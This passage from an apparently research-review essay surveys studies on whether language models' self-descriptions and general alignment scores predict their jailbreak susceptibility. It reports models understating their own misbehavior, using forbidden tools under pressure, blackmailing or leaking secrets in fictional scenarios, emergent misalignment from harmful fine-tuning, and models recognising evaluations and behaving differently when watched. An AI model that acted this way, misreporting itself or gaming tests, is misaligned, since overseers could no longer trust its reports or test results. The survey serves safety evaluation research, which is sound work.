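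Much stronger models also have uneven weaknesses. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), a single attempt at persuasion succeeded 0.42% of the time against Fable 5, 3.00% against Opus 4.8 and 7.63% against Fable 5.1. Against Fable 5.1, the single attempt did almost as well as a long automated search, and the most effective attack was not the same for all three models. These differences would matter to a security engineer even if the models' average scores were equal. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *SoK* that two attacks with similar success rates may also exploit different weaknesses and need different defenses.

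These results suggest that jailbreak susceptibility is better described as a profile than as one trait or several unrelated ones. A profile is a set of scores, one for each kind of attack, that tend to rise and fall together but can't replace one another, much like a pupil's marks in different subjects. If one model is much more robust than another overall, it usually stays ahead when the attack changes. When two models are closer, which one ranks higher often depends on the attack, and sometimes on the system prompt.

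Researchers who want the general component can average over attacks. If success rates under any two attacks correlate at *r*, the average over *k* attacks measures what they share with a reliability of

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If scores on different attacks correlate at about .60, as Park and colleagues' data suggest, a single attack has a reliability of about .60 and the average of five has a reliability of about .88. A study that relates stated values to a single attack therefore relies on a much weaker measure of susceptibility than one that averages five.

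Averaging across attacks has a drawback, because different attacks may relate to values in different ways. On the security view, there is no reason to expect a model's endorsement of harmlessness to predict how it handles an optimised string. It is much more plausible that endorsement predicts resistance to persuasion, and a study that pooled the two kinds of attack could hide a real correlation.

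## Does what a model says about itself predict what it does?

Averaging over several attacks gives a fairly reliable measure of susceptibility. A model's stated values are harder to interpret, because its questionnaire scores can be almost the same every time and still predict its behavior poorly. If self-descriptions don't match behavior in ordinary conversations, they are unlikely to match behavior under attack.

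Two studies from 2025 found a poor match between what models say about themselves and what they do. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models personality questionnaires and then tasks adapted from psychology, such as a card game that measures appetite for risk. Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction that research on people predicts, close to the 50% expected by chance. Telling the models to be agreeable made them describe themselves as far more agreeable but hardly changed how often they gave in to a user's opinion.

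Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, asked models whether they agreed with each of 56 values in 132 scenarios, such as health care in Nigeria. The models then chose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it. On a scale where 1 means the two answers always match, scores ranged from .18 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to .56 for GPT-4o mini. But the models only picked a sentence describing an action, so the scores compare two kinds of statement.

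The personality result is also open to objection, because psychologists designed those questionnaires for people, and an assistant's extraversion score may not correspond to anything it does. A better questionnaire might have predicted behavior well.

### Self-described caution and observed caution

To test this, Contreras wrote a questionnaire about things that language models do and gave it to 25 models from 17 developers. A factor analysis of their answers gave five dimensions: responsiveness, deference, boldness, verbosity and guardedness (caution and a readiness to refuse). All five reappeared when Contreras analysed two halves of the data separately, so the questionnaire measures something stable.

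To see whether the scores predict behavior, Contreras gave each model 20 everyday prompts, five times each, which produced 2,500 answers. The prompts invited certain behavior without requiring it. One asked for restaurant recommendations in a way that left room for strong opinions. Three language models rated all the answers on the five dimensions, and 151 people rated 300 of them. The human and model ratings correlated at .51 on average, so they reflected real differences between the models tested.

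Models' self-descriptions barely tracked those differences. The average correlation between a model's questionnaire score and human ratings of its behavior was .09, with a 95% interval from −.07 to .18. For guardedness, the dimension closest to harmlessness, the correlation was −.14, even though the human ratings were most reliable on that dimension and correlated at .63 with machine ratings.

Unreliable measurement can't explain the result. Spearman's formula estimates what the correlation would be with perfect measures, using the two reliabilities for guardedness given earlier:

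−.14 / √(.936 × .62) = −.14 / .76 = −.18

The interval for the uncorrected correlation runs from −.49 to .16, and correction raises the upper end to about .21. A standard interval would be somewhat wider, with an upper end of about .35 after correction. A modest positive link is therefore possible, but a strong one is unlikely.

Some individual mismatches are large. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded than average, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

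Verbosity is a partial exception, with a correlation of .40, or .71 after correction. It is the easiest of the five to observe, and models' self-descriptions may be less biased toward favorable answers on it. Still, models that described themselves as wordy wrote barely more words than the others (a correlation of .12).

Responsiveness draws on 11 of the 12 kinds of behavior that Contreras wrote items about, and amounts to a broad "good assistant" factor. It concerns how models describe themselves, whereas the general alignment factor concerns how they behave. Responsiveness scores correlated at .53 with ratings by language models but at only .18 with ratings by people. This may be because the models describing themselves and the models rating them share an idea of what a good assistant sounds like. A researcher who used only ratings by language models would have concluded that this part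 of the questionnaire worked well.

Guardedness is nearly uncorrelated with the other four dimensions (|r| ≤ .09). So a model that presents itself as a good assistant doesn't necessarily present itself as one that refuses more. A questionnaire about good values in general could easily miss guardedness, the more specific trait that matters for jailbreaks.

In one result that points the other way, models that described themselves as guarded tended to use more stock refusal phrases (.39). But the interval includes zero, and people rated the models that used more of these phrases as less guarded, so Contreras doesn't treat the phrase count as a valid measure of caution. A more serious limitation is that the study's 20 everyday prompts give a model few occasions to refuse. Self-described guardedness might predict behavior better on harmful requests.

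The result is nevertheless a problem under Campbell and Fiske's matrix, because self-described and observed caution, supposedly two measures of one trait, showed no convergent validity. Even two kinds of self-report disagreed. Contreras's statements to rate and scenarios with four possible responses ranked the models in unrelated orders (an average correlation of −.07). Caution isn't quite the same as endorsing harmlessness, but there is little reason to expect a questionnaire about harmlessness to predict behavior much better.

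### Specific intentions and general traits

Broad personality traits also predict particular actions poorly in people, with correlations that rarely exceed .20. According to the theory of planned behavior, a person's intention to do a specific thing in a specific situation is a better guide, and studies have found that it correlates with behavior at about .47. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested whether the same holds for language models. For example, a model might rate whether it is "someone who is cautious" (a general item) or whether it intends to turn over cards carefully in the card game it is about to play (a specific one).

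Eleven models completed four tasks. A card game measured risk-taking. To test sycophancy, the models judged moral dilemmas and could change their answers to agree with someone else. To test honesty, they stated their confidence in factual answers, then stated it again later. A word-sorting task measured implicit bias, the tendency to pair social groups with stereotyped words.

Each model did each task under 54 conditions, which varied the randomness of its answers, its standing instructions and the policy the questionnaire asked about, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains. The correlations are therefore *within* each model. They show whether a model's behavior changes when its self-description changes, but not whether models with different self-descriptions behave differently.

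When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, specific self-reports predicted behavior on the first three tasks with an average correlation of .40, close to that found in people. The best general personality scores correlated with behavior on the same tasks at only .06 or .07, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers then put the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations and changed nothing else.

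| Task | Self-report and behavior, same conversation | Self-report and behavior, separate conversations | Behavior in one arrangement and in the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

The figures for honesty use the model's attitude to being well calibrated, and the others use its stated intention. When statements and behavior were measured in separate conversations instead of the same one, most of the link between them remained for honesty, but it disappeared for sycophancy. For implicit bias, the link was negative in both setups. The more firmly a model said it intended to sort the words without bias, the more stereotyped its sorting was, so its stated intention predicted the opposite behavior.

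Kocielnik and colleagues propose two mechanisms that could link what a model says about itself to what it does. In *common-cause coupling*, training shapes both, so they correlate even if the model never sees its earlier answers. In *context priming*, the questionnaire influences the behavior. A language model continues the text it is given, so if that text includes its own answers about standing firm, it becomes more likely to stand firm.

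The last column of the table helps to tell these apart. Behavior in the implicit bias task was almost identical with and without the questionnaire in view, so a common cause must explain the link. But the questionnaire changed sycophantic behavior, which was unrelated across the two arrangements even though the models' descriptions of their sycophancy stayed fairly stable (.59). For Qwen 235B, the order almost reversed (−.96), so the conditions that made it most sycophantic with the questionnaire in view made it least sycophantic without it.

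The results most relevant to jailbreaks come from testing self-descriptions and behavior in separate conversations, because an attacker's conversation doesn't begin with the model's answers to a questionnaire. In separate conversations, only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a positive link overall between what they said about themselves and what they did. Giving the models detailed characters to play made their self-descriptions steadier in most cases but didn't restore the link in any of the other nine. The link disappeared on the sycophancy task, the one most like a persuasive jailbreak, since both involve giving way to a user.

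### Whether the answers are about the model itself

A model's accurate self-description may not reflect self-knowledge. When asked whether it would abandon a correct answer if a user objects, a model can base its reply on text about AI assistants in its training data. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models about their own behavior and about that of capable AI agents in general, to separate self-knowledge from general knowledge about AI.

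The study used nine tests, including tests of sycophancy, lying under pressure and breaking company policy. Each test covered a range of situations. For sycophancy, these were academic subjects, and the model predicted how often it would give up a correct answer in each one. A high correlation between predicted and actual rates means that the model correctly predicted in which situations it was more likely to misbehave. The study included nine models, three of them tested both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

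| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| Its answer about itself, given a description of the situation | .04 |
| Its answer about AI in general, given the same description | .16 |
| Its answer about itself, given the exact test questions | .24 |
| Its answer about AI in general, given the exact test questions | .28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact test questions | .35 |
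| Other models' actual behavior | .53 |

More detail helped considerably, but asking a model about itself was no better than asking it about AI in general. A model's predictions fit other models' behavior almost as well as its own (.25 versus .27). When the researchers gave a model its own past results, it made worse use of them than a different model did. The study detected no advantage for the most capable models, although a small one is possible.

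The word "I" made the models' answers more flattering. On tests where a high rate would be harmful, models estimated their own rate to be about 15 percentage points lower than the rate for AI in general.

If each model mostly describes a typical assistant, the models' answers leave out the differences needed to rank them. However, the correlations in the table concern how a single model's behavior varies between situations, not its overall level. A model could be very bad at saying which subjects make it sycophantic and still be right that it is less sycophantic than other models. Contreras made that kind of comparison, and the results were also poor, so each study covers the main gap in the other.

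### Predicting refusals

Models seem able to predict whether they will refuse a plain request. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked four models whether they would refuse each of 300 requests on sensitive topics, ranging from clearly safe to clearly harmful, then gave them the same requests in fresh conversations. The predictions were right 95.7% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 93.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, 88.9% for GPT-5.2 and 80.0% for Llama 3.1 405B.

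This looks like the opposite of what Contreras found, but the question is much easier. The model sees the exact request and gives a yes-or-no answer about what it will do next. Most of the requests are also easy to classify. The models refused only 0.3% of the borderline requests, which made up a third of the set, and 57% of the "likely harmful" ones, which made up a sixth. If they also answered every milder request and refused every clearly harmful one, someone who knew nothing about the particular model could be right about 93% of the time by predicting refusal for the two most harmful levels and compliance for the rest. High accuracy on this test is therefore weak evidence of self-knowledge.

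Accuracy fell sharply, to between 56% and 79%, on requests that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Some of that fall is unavoidable. If a model refuses a request in one wording out of three, the best constant guess, that it will answer, is right only two-thirds of the time. But low accuracy on these requests is still a problem for predicting jailbreaks, because an attack moves a request that the model would refuse towards or over the boundary between refusing and answering.

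The models' wrong predictions were often overconfident. Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly predicted a refusal 60 times and compliance only three times, so most of its errors made it sound stricter than it was. Llama erred in the same direction. GPT-5.2 erred in both directions, but it gave 80% of its wrong predictions the highest possible confidence.

### Self-descriptions after harmful training

The strongest evidence that self-descriptions can be accurate comes from models that researchers deliberately made worse. As the work on personas showed, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior can make it harmful much more widely, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, produced this effect in three sizes of GPT-4.1 by training them on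 wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code. They then tried to reverse it by training the same models on correct answers or secure code.

Researchers asked language models whether they were good or evil, harmless or harmful, and so on, before harmful training, after it, and again after corrective training. Sometimes they asked indirectly, by having a model answer an unrelated question in one of two languages, each of which stood for a trait. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average self-assessed misalignment rose from .04 to .53 after the harmful training, then fell to .19 after the corrective training. Across all 15 versions of the models, the rank correlation between self-assessed and measured harmfulness was .79.

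That is far higher than anything Contreras found, probably because the models differed so much more. Some of these versions were thoroughly harmful and others were ordinary assistants. When asked to choose between harmless and harmful actions, all three original models chose the harmless one every time, so their answers could distinguish them from a corrupted model but not from each other. A questionnaire on harmlessness would have the same problem with commercial assistants, since nearly all of them would presumably endorse harmlessness.

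Corrective training also improved the models' self-descriptions more than their behavior. In the models trained on wrong trivia, it lowered self-assessed harmfulness from .62 to .14 but measured harmfulness only from .71 to .43. Part of this gap may be due to the scoring, because the researchers counted only the most harmful of ten answers to each prompt. That scoring is still relevant to jailbreaks, because an attacker who can try ten times can use the most harmful answer.

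A later study found that whether a model's description of itself matches its behavior depends on the harmful training it received. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained copies of Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad material. They showed each copy descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled more. Copies trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice chose the misaligned system in 96% to 100% of trials. Copies trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice chose the aligned system every time, even though they gave at least one harmful answer in ten tries on 65% to 97% of test questions.

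The second group also usually rejected its own most harmful answers. When the researchers showed the insecure-code copy one of its own answers beside an alternative, it picked its own 97% of the time if that answer was harmless and 14% of the time if it was very harmful. A company that relied on such a model's account of itself would have judged it safe.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Both also used a set of self-assessment questions that mixed choices between opposed traits with numerical and other ratings. On the combined score, the copies that had chosen the aligned system rated themselves as more misaligned than the original Qwen model did (.28 to .41, against .04). The GPT-4.1 versions trained on insecure code scored in the same range, at .36. Harmful training apparently shifted these models' self-descriptions part of the way toward misalignment. The shift appeared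 in the average over all these questions but not when the models compared themselves with two full descriptions of AI systems, so a single test of self-description can mislead.

An accurate answer also doesn't show that a model has observed its own behavior. A model trained into a malicious character can call itself malicious because such a character would say so. In preliminary measurements inside the models, Weckauff and colleagues found that harmful behavior and self-assessment corresponded to nearly unrelated patterns of activity. If this is confirmed, training could easily change the behavior without changing the self-assessment, or the reverse.

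### From self-description to behavior under attack

In general, the closer a question comes to the actual situation, the better the answer predicts behavior. Specific intentions predicted behavior better than personality scores, and exact test questions worked better than descriptions. Even without an attacker, what a model says about itself can fail to predict what it does in a new setting. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models expressed more concern for others and for the environment when researchers elicited their preferences than they showed in games where acting on that concern meant giving something up.

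A jailbreak attack deliberately changes the situation a model is in, and it affects some models much more than others. In the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), attacks raised the overall rate of unsafe answers from 11.1% to 18.7%, but three of the systems gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. Even a questionnaire that perfectly described each model's ordinary behavior would not show how an attack changes that behavior.

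One of the nine tests that Blandfort and Pawar used comes closest to describing an attack to a model and asking how it would respond. In this test, a model working as an agent comes under increasing pressure to use a forbidden tool. Asked about themselves, models almost always denied that they would use it, and they understated their actual rate by 42 percentage points on average. Seeing the exact scenarios hardly improved their predictions of which ones would lead them to use the tool (a correlation of .06). When the question was about AI in general, the correlation rose to .43. The models evidently had some relevant knowledge that their answers about themselves didn't reflect.

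A model would also have difficulty predicting which deceptive attacks would work on it. People cannot list the lies they would believe, because they stop believing a lie once they recognise it. Similarly, a model that could pick out the false stories that would work on it would already be partly protected against them. Optimised strings are even harder to predict, because the model could not tell from their meaning that they would work. If an attack replaces the assistant with another character, the assistant would have to predict what that character will do.

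Self-prediction is more likely to be accurate for attacks that rely on open persuasion or persistence. People often know that they give in to nagging and still give in. A model could in principle predict the same weakness in itself, although the results for sycophancy and the forbidden tool are not encouraging.

Nobody appears to have published a study that correlates questionnaire scores, or models' predictions of their own resistance, with attack success rates across many models, though such a study would settle the question. Some work comes close. Chiu and colleagues inferred models' values from their choices in 3,000 dilemmas and found that these values could predict risky behavior on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. But a model's choices in dilemmas are closer to behavior than its descriptions of its values are. *The Better Angels of Machine Personality* (2024) reports that models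 with different Myers-Briggs personality traits differed in their susceptibility to three jailbreak attacks, and that extraverted and "feeling" models were among the more susceptible. Those traits describe a model's general style, so the result doesn't show whether endorsing harmlessness makes a difference.

Helm and colleagues could predict attack success rates even from models' answers to harmless prompts, so what a model writes can contain information about its robustness. But they did not ask any model to describe itself.

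A study that properly tests whether models' self-descriptions predict their jailbreak susceptibility is still missing, and it would need more models than most researchers have used. Contreras calculates that it would take about 50 to have a good chance of confirming a true correlation of .40, and fewer would be enough only if the correlation were stronger. The study should attack the models with their external filters off and report results for persuasion separately from those for optimised strings. It should also ask each model about AI in general, as Blandfort and Pawar did, to check whether any successful prediction is specific to the model that made it. On present evidence, general questionnaires would probably predict very little. Specific questions about giving in to persuasion, worded to make denial less likely, are the most likely to predict more.

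## Do models that behave well also resist attack?

A model's behavior in other situations, as well as its self-descriptions, may be a guide to how it will act under attack. Several groups have compared this behavior across models, and their data can show whether models that are honest, refuse plainly harmful requests and accept correction also resist attack. If they do, robustness would look like one part of a general tendency to behave well.

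Most of this research uses principal component analysis, which summarises many scores in a few numbers. Suppose researchers give every model 37 tests. They rescale the tests so that each has the same average and spread, then find the weighted sum of the 37 scores that varies most from model to model. That sum is the first principal component. If models that do well on one test tend to do well on the rest, this number captures most of the differences between models. A test's loading is its correlation with the component, and the squared loading is the share of variance that the test and the component have in common. The average of the squared loadings is the share of the total variance that the component explains. Even random scores have a first component, so researchers also use parallel analysis, which shuffles or simulates scores to see how large that component would be by chance.

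### A general alignment factor

In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models from nine developers on 904 scenarios that put them under pressure. The scenarios cover 37 behaviors in six categories: honesty, safety, non-manipulation, robustness, corrigibility (accepting human correction and control) and scheming (covertly pursuing other goals). In one, a user wants help with the pitch for a subscription business that spends $150 to win each customer and takes in about $60 before the customer leaves. If the model objects, the user replies that Uber lost money for years too. If it objects again, the user mentions having raised $2 million for an earlier company. The model should keep objecting. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each conversation from 1 to 5.

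The scores tended to rise and fall together. Correlations between pairs of behaviors averaged .54, and 95% were positive. The first component explained 60.2% of the variance, and the second explained 7.8%. In random data, the first component would rarely have explained more than 14%. Petrova and Burden compare their result to the *g* factor in intelligence research, the common element in people's scores on very different mental tests. Their result is the strongest evidence yet for a general alignment factor.

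Robustness is less closely related to the general factor than most other behaviors are. The three robustness behaviors have loadings of .800, .493 and .428, whereas the mean loading for non-manipulation is .907. Squaring the loadings shows that the robustness behaviors share on average about 35% of their variance with the general factor, compared with about 82% for the non-manipulation behaviors.

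### Which kinds of resistance follow the factor

The 35% figure does not show the large difference between kinds of attack. It also depends on how Petrova and Burden define robustness, because two behaviors they list under non-manipulation are close to jailbreak resistance. These are resisting attempts to elicit harmful behavior and resisting requests that escalate gradually, as when a user begins with innocent questions about passwords and ends by asking how to get into someone else's account.

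| Behavior | Category | Loading | Variance shared with the general factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting attempts to elicit harmful behavior | Non-manipulation | .954 | 91% |
| Resisting gradual escalation | Non-manipulation | .904 | 82% |
| Rejecting malicious standing instructions | Safety | .872 | 76% |
| General adversarial robustness | Robustness | .800 | 64% |
| Refusing to produce harmful content | Safety | .663 | 44% |
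| Handling answers that an attacker has begun | Robustness | .493 | 24% |
| Respecting the order of precedence among instructions | Robustness | .428 | 18% |

Models that behave well in general are also very good at resisting manipulation and escalation, but they are only somewhat better than others when an attacker supplies the start of the answer. This is roughly what we would expect if the security view is right about technical attacks but wrong about persuasion. Supplying the start of an answer exploits the way a model continues text, without giving it a reason to comply. Precedence among instructions concerns whose instructions the model should follow, which has little to do with caring about harm.

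Models' scores for answers begun by an attacker ranged from 1.80 to 4.76, so a lack of variation doesn't explain this behavior's weak loading. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. Treating the loadings as ordinary correlations across 24 models gives a 95% interval of .11 to .75 for this behavior and .79 to .96 for a typical non-manipulation behavior.

The size of the gap is less certain, because the first component reflects whichever kind of behavior has the most tests. Petrova and Burden measured eight behaviors each for honesty, non-manipulation and scheming, but only three for robustness. If they had tested thirty kinds of attack and three kinds of honesty, the first component would have reflected robustness much more, and honesty might have looked like the outlier.

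Robustness was also the lowest-scoring category for 14 of the 24 models, including the best three. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which came first overall, scored 4.88 on safety and 4.03 on robustness. This shows that the robustness scenarios were hard for good models, but they could be harder than the other scenarios and still measure the same ability.

The developers' profiles are better evidence that the traits are separate, because the developers rank differently on robustness than they do overall. Anthropic's models averaged about 4.5 overall and OpenAI's about 4.1, but on robustness OpenAI's averaged 4.43 and Anthropic's 3.92. Google's models averaged 4.30 on corrigibility and 3.29 on robustness. Each average covers three or four models, so the profiles may change as more models come out.

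### Weaker correlations in two other studies

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found much less in common between alignment tests. They ran 33 tests on 13 of the company's models, from o3 to GPT-5.5. The tests came from many sources and covered topics including deception, sycophancy, harmful requests and health advice. The average correlation between tests was .107, and the first component explained 28.2% of the variance. Both figures are higher than shuffled scores would give, so the tests do share something. But the tests the researchers name when describing this component mostly concern deception, factual accuracy, health advice and sycophancy, and none is a jailbreak test.

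They also checked whether the component predicts scores on tests that weren't used to calculate it. They left out one test at a time, calculated the component from the other 32, and compared it with the models' scores on the missing test. The correlation averaged .288, and a correlation of that size corresponds to only about 8% of the variance. A model's general standing therefore only weakly predicts how it will do on an unfamiliar test.

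Some tests that were supposed to measure the same thing disagreed. Two tests of sycophancy correlated strongly, but two tests of reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored) did not. Low correlations between traits mean little if different measures of a single trait don't agree either, as Campbell and Fiske showed with data on schoolchildren.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, audited safety benchmarks for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. Three benchmarks covered enough models to compare:

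- AgentHarm gives a model harmful tasks with several steps and measures how much of each one it completes.
- InjecAgent measures whether a model obeys malicious instructions that someone has hidden in the material a tool returns.
- R-Judge has a model judge records of agents' actions. For their comparisons, Wang and colleagues mainly used the share of harmless records that the model correctly called harmless.

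R-Judge correlated at .30 with InjecAgent and at .02 with AgentHarm, while InjecAgent and AgentHarm correlated at −.33. With about 20 models, none of these correlations is distinguishable from zero. Some models scored as safe on one benchmark and unsafe on another. On scales where 1 is safest, Llama 3.1 70B scored .78 on AgentHarm and .35 on InjecAgent, while GPT-4o mini scored .31 and .89.

Wang and colleagues then analysed these three benchmarks together with two knowledge tests. The median correlation was .22, and parallel analysis retained no factors.

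| | Petrova and Burden | Jagadeesh and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures | 37 behaviors | 33 tests | 3 safety benchmarks, 2 knowledge tests |
| Models | 24 | 13 | 18 |
| Typical correlation | .54 | .11 | .22 |
| Share of variance explained by first component | 60.2% | 28.2% | 40.8% |
| Most that random scores would usually give | 14% | 21% | 44% |

The last row is needed to interpret the one above it. With only five measures, random scores can easily produce a first component of 40.8%, so it is not necessarily more impressive than one of 28.2%.

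The correlation in the same audit that bears most directly on jailbreaks is much higher. Wang and colleagues gave the models 50 forbidden requests in three published jailbreak templates. After they adjusted for the knowledge tests, AgentHarm scores correlated at .72 with safety under these jailbreaks across 19 models. Resampling whole developers gave a wide interval, from .17 to .97. The corresponding correlation was .21 for InjecAgent and −.11 for R-Judge.

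Models that did less harm when given a harmful task also tended to resist jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues call this convergent evidence because both tests measure compliance with harmful requests. They don't take it as evidence of general safety, which seems right. AgentHarm scores correlated at only .13 with whether a model avoided blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios, which is also good behavior but doesn't involve refusing a user. There is little sign in these data that other kinds of good conduct go with jailbreak resistance.

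AgentHarm is flawed for this purpose, though, because it counts a model as safe if it tries to do the harmful task and fails. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weakest models on the list, had the best score.

### Judges, developers and the range of models

Method variance probably explains part of the disagreement between the studies. A single judge scored all of Petrova and Burden's conversations on the same scale, and the conversations were similar in style. If the judge responded to a model's general tone, this would have raised every correlation, just as classmates' overall impressions made ratings of courtesy correlate with ratings of honesty. The other two studies used tests with different formats and scoring methods, so a shared impression was less likely to affect their results.

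Petrova and Burden checked their judge against human ratings of 50 conversations, and the scores correlated at .84. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro also judged about 450 conversations and largely agreed with it (.77 and .72), and there was no sign that Claude favored other Claude models. These results support the scores, but people and other models might respond to the same tone as the judge. The judge and the human raters agreed well on how good a conversation was but hardly at all on which specific faults the model had committed (.11, where 1 is perfect agreement). This is consistent with an influence of tone, since it would be natural if the scores partly reflected an overall impression.

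The studies also differ in how varied their models are. Average scores on Petrova and Burden's list range from 2.92 for Mistral Large 3 to 4.66 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. OpenAI's researchers tested only recent OpenAI models. Two of these, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 Mini, were also on that list, where they scored 4.53 and 4.28. Under the usual statistical assumptions, a correlation of .60 in a varied group falls to about .35 in a group that varies half as much on one of the two measures.

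Restricting the list to one company also removes the differences between developers, which can be large. Wang and colleagues tested 41 models for jailbreak safety and adjusted the results for the models' knowledge. Among developers with at least three models each, the developer accounted for roughly 57% of the remaining variation in jailbreak safety and about 34% in avoiding blackmail and leaks.

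The general alignment factor may therefore reflect differences between companies as much as differences between models. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that developers' training habits could produce their result. The weak correlations among OpenAI's models fit this explanation, but the narrow range would also weaken them, and the data can't separate the two explanations. Which one is right matters a great deal to anyone who thinks the factor is a disposition inside each model. It matters less to someone choosing between assistants, because a company's good record on honesty would be a reason to expect robustness either way.

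Small samples, including OpenAI's 13 models, make all of this less certain. Wang and colleagues saw an apparent trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm in their first seven models, with a correlation of −.64, but it disappeared when they expanded the sample to 18. When they drew random sets of seven from those 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least .50, positive or negative.

### Capability as a common cause

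More capable models might do better on alignment tests simply because they understand the situation better. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that many safety benchmarks largely tracked general capability. Petrova and Burden's factor also tracks capability. Across the 19 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of ability, the factor correlated with the index at .72, so the two share about half their variance.

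Researchers can estimate how much of a correlation survives once they remove the influence of capability. If *x* and *y* are two behaviors and *c* is capability, the adjusted correlation is

(*r*ₓᵧ − *r*ₓ꜀ × *r*ᵧ꜀) / √((1 − *r*ₓ꜀²)(1 − *r*ᵧ꜀²))

If honesty and robustness correlate at .50, and each correlates at .60 with capability, then controlling for capability reduces their correlation to (.50 − .36) / .64, or about .22. Capability would account for more than half of the apparent link.

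Unlike Petrova and Burden, Jagadeesh and colleagues report correlations adjusted for capability. The adjustment lowered their average correlation from .107 to .063, and the correlation between the first component and a left-out test fell from .288 to .165. The first component still explained 28.8% of the remaining variation. Capability therefore explained some, but not all, of the shared variation among OpenAI's models.

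For jailbreaks in particular, capability seems to be a minor cause. Its correlation with jailbreak safety was .08 across 21 models in the audit by Wang and colleagues, and .34 when they extended the list to 41. It was about .31 in the public attack competition that AISI analysed. If capability were the only link between general good behavior and jailbreak resistance, the two would correlate at roughly .72 × .34 = .24. Petrova and Burden found .80 for general adversarial robustness. The calculation mixes studies with different tests and measures of capability, but the gap is wide enough that something else must contribute, whether a disposition in the models, the care their developers took or the judge's overall impression.

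More capable models don't behave better on every measure. In the original set of 21 models, those with more knowledge were more likely to blackmail or leak secrets in the fictional scenarios (the correlation between knowledge and safety was −.44). Across 40 models, the correlation weakened to −.16.

Adjusting for capability can also remove some of the effect of safety work. The companies with the most capable models are often the ones that can afford the most safety work, so part of the apparent effect of capability may come from that work.

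### Ceiling effects on plain harmful requests

Shared judges and shared causes raise correlations, but ceiling effects lower them. A ceiling effect occurs when a test is so easy that almost every model scores near the top, as the newest assistants do on plain harmful requests.

Wang and colleagues gave the models openly harmful prompts from a standard test, and every model refused between 83% and 100% of them. These refusal rates correlated at only .24 with AgentHarm scores, although both tests concern willingness to help with harm. AgentHarm scores varied far more, from .24 to .89. Petrova and Burden's models also scored high on refusing to produce harmful content, averaging 4.65 out of 5, so that behavior's loading of .663 on the general factor probably understates the connection. Almost every model did well on three other behaviors, which had loadings below .50.

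Wang and colleagues also found that a jailbreak test correlated less strongly with AgentHarm when many models reached the test's ceiling. With just one template, 11 of 22 models refused every request, and the correlation was .50. When they averaged over three templates, no model was at the ceiling, and the correlation rose to .72. Some of the increase may have occurred because an average is more reliable than a single score.

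Comparing default safety with robustness would require plain requests that models sometimes grant. Harmful tasks for agents seem to be a good source of them.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that some of Anthropic's models recognised evaluations and changed their behaviour. In its 2026 Risk Report, the company accepts that this makes such tests weaker evidence of alignment, and that models may notice tests more consistently than researchers believe.

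AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes related problems in the institute's pre-release tests of models. In 96% of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

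Awareness of this kind could produce a general alignment factor even if models have no general alignment trait. If some models notice tests more often than others and behave well whenever they do, they will score higher on honesty, corrigibility and robustness. This requires models to differ in how often they notice tests. If every model recognised nearly every test, awareness would push all the scores towards the ceiling and hide real differences between models.

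Awareness of being tested may also affect robustness tests more than others, because a well-known jailbreak template is a much more obvious sign of a test than a question about a business pitch. A model that recognizes the test could look more robust than it is, and its robustness score would then be a weaker predictor of its ordinary conduct.

It is hard to tell how much any of this affected the three studies. AISI's figure comes from one test of a model newer than any in those studies, and a model can identify a situation as a possible test without acting differently. Jagadeesh and colleagues also ran a training experiment in the same paper. The gains were smaller, but didn't disappear, on tests built from real users' conversations, which are harder to recognise as tests.

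### How much robustness shares with good behavior

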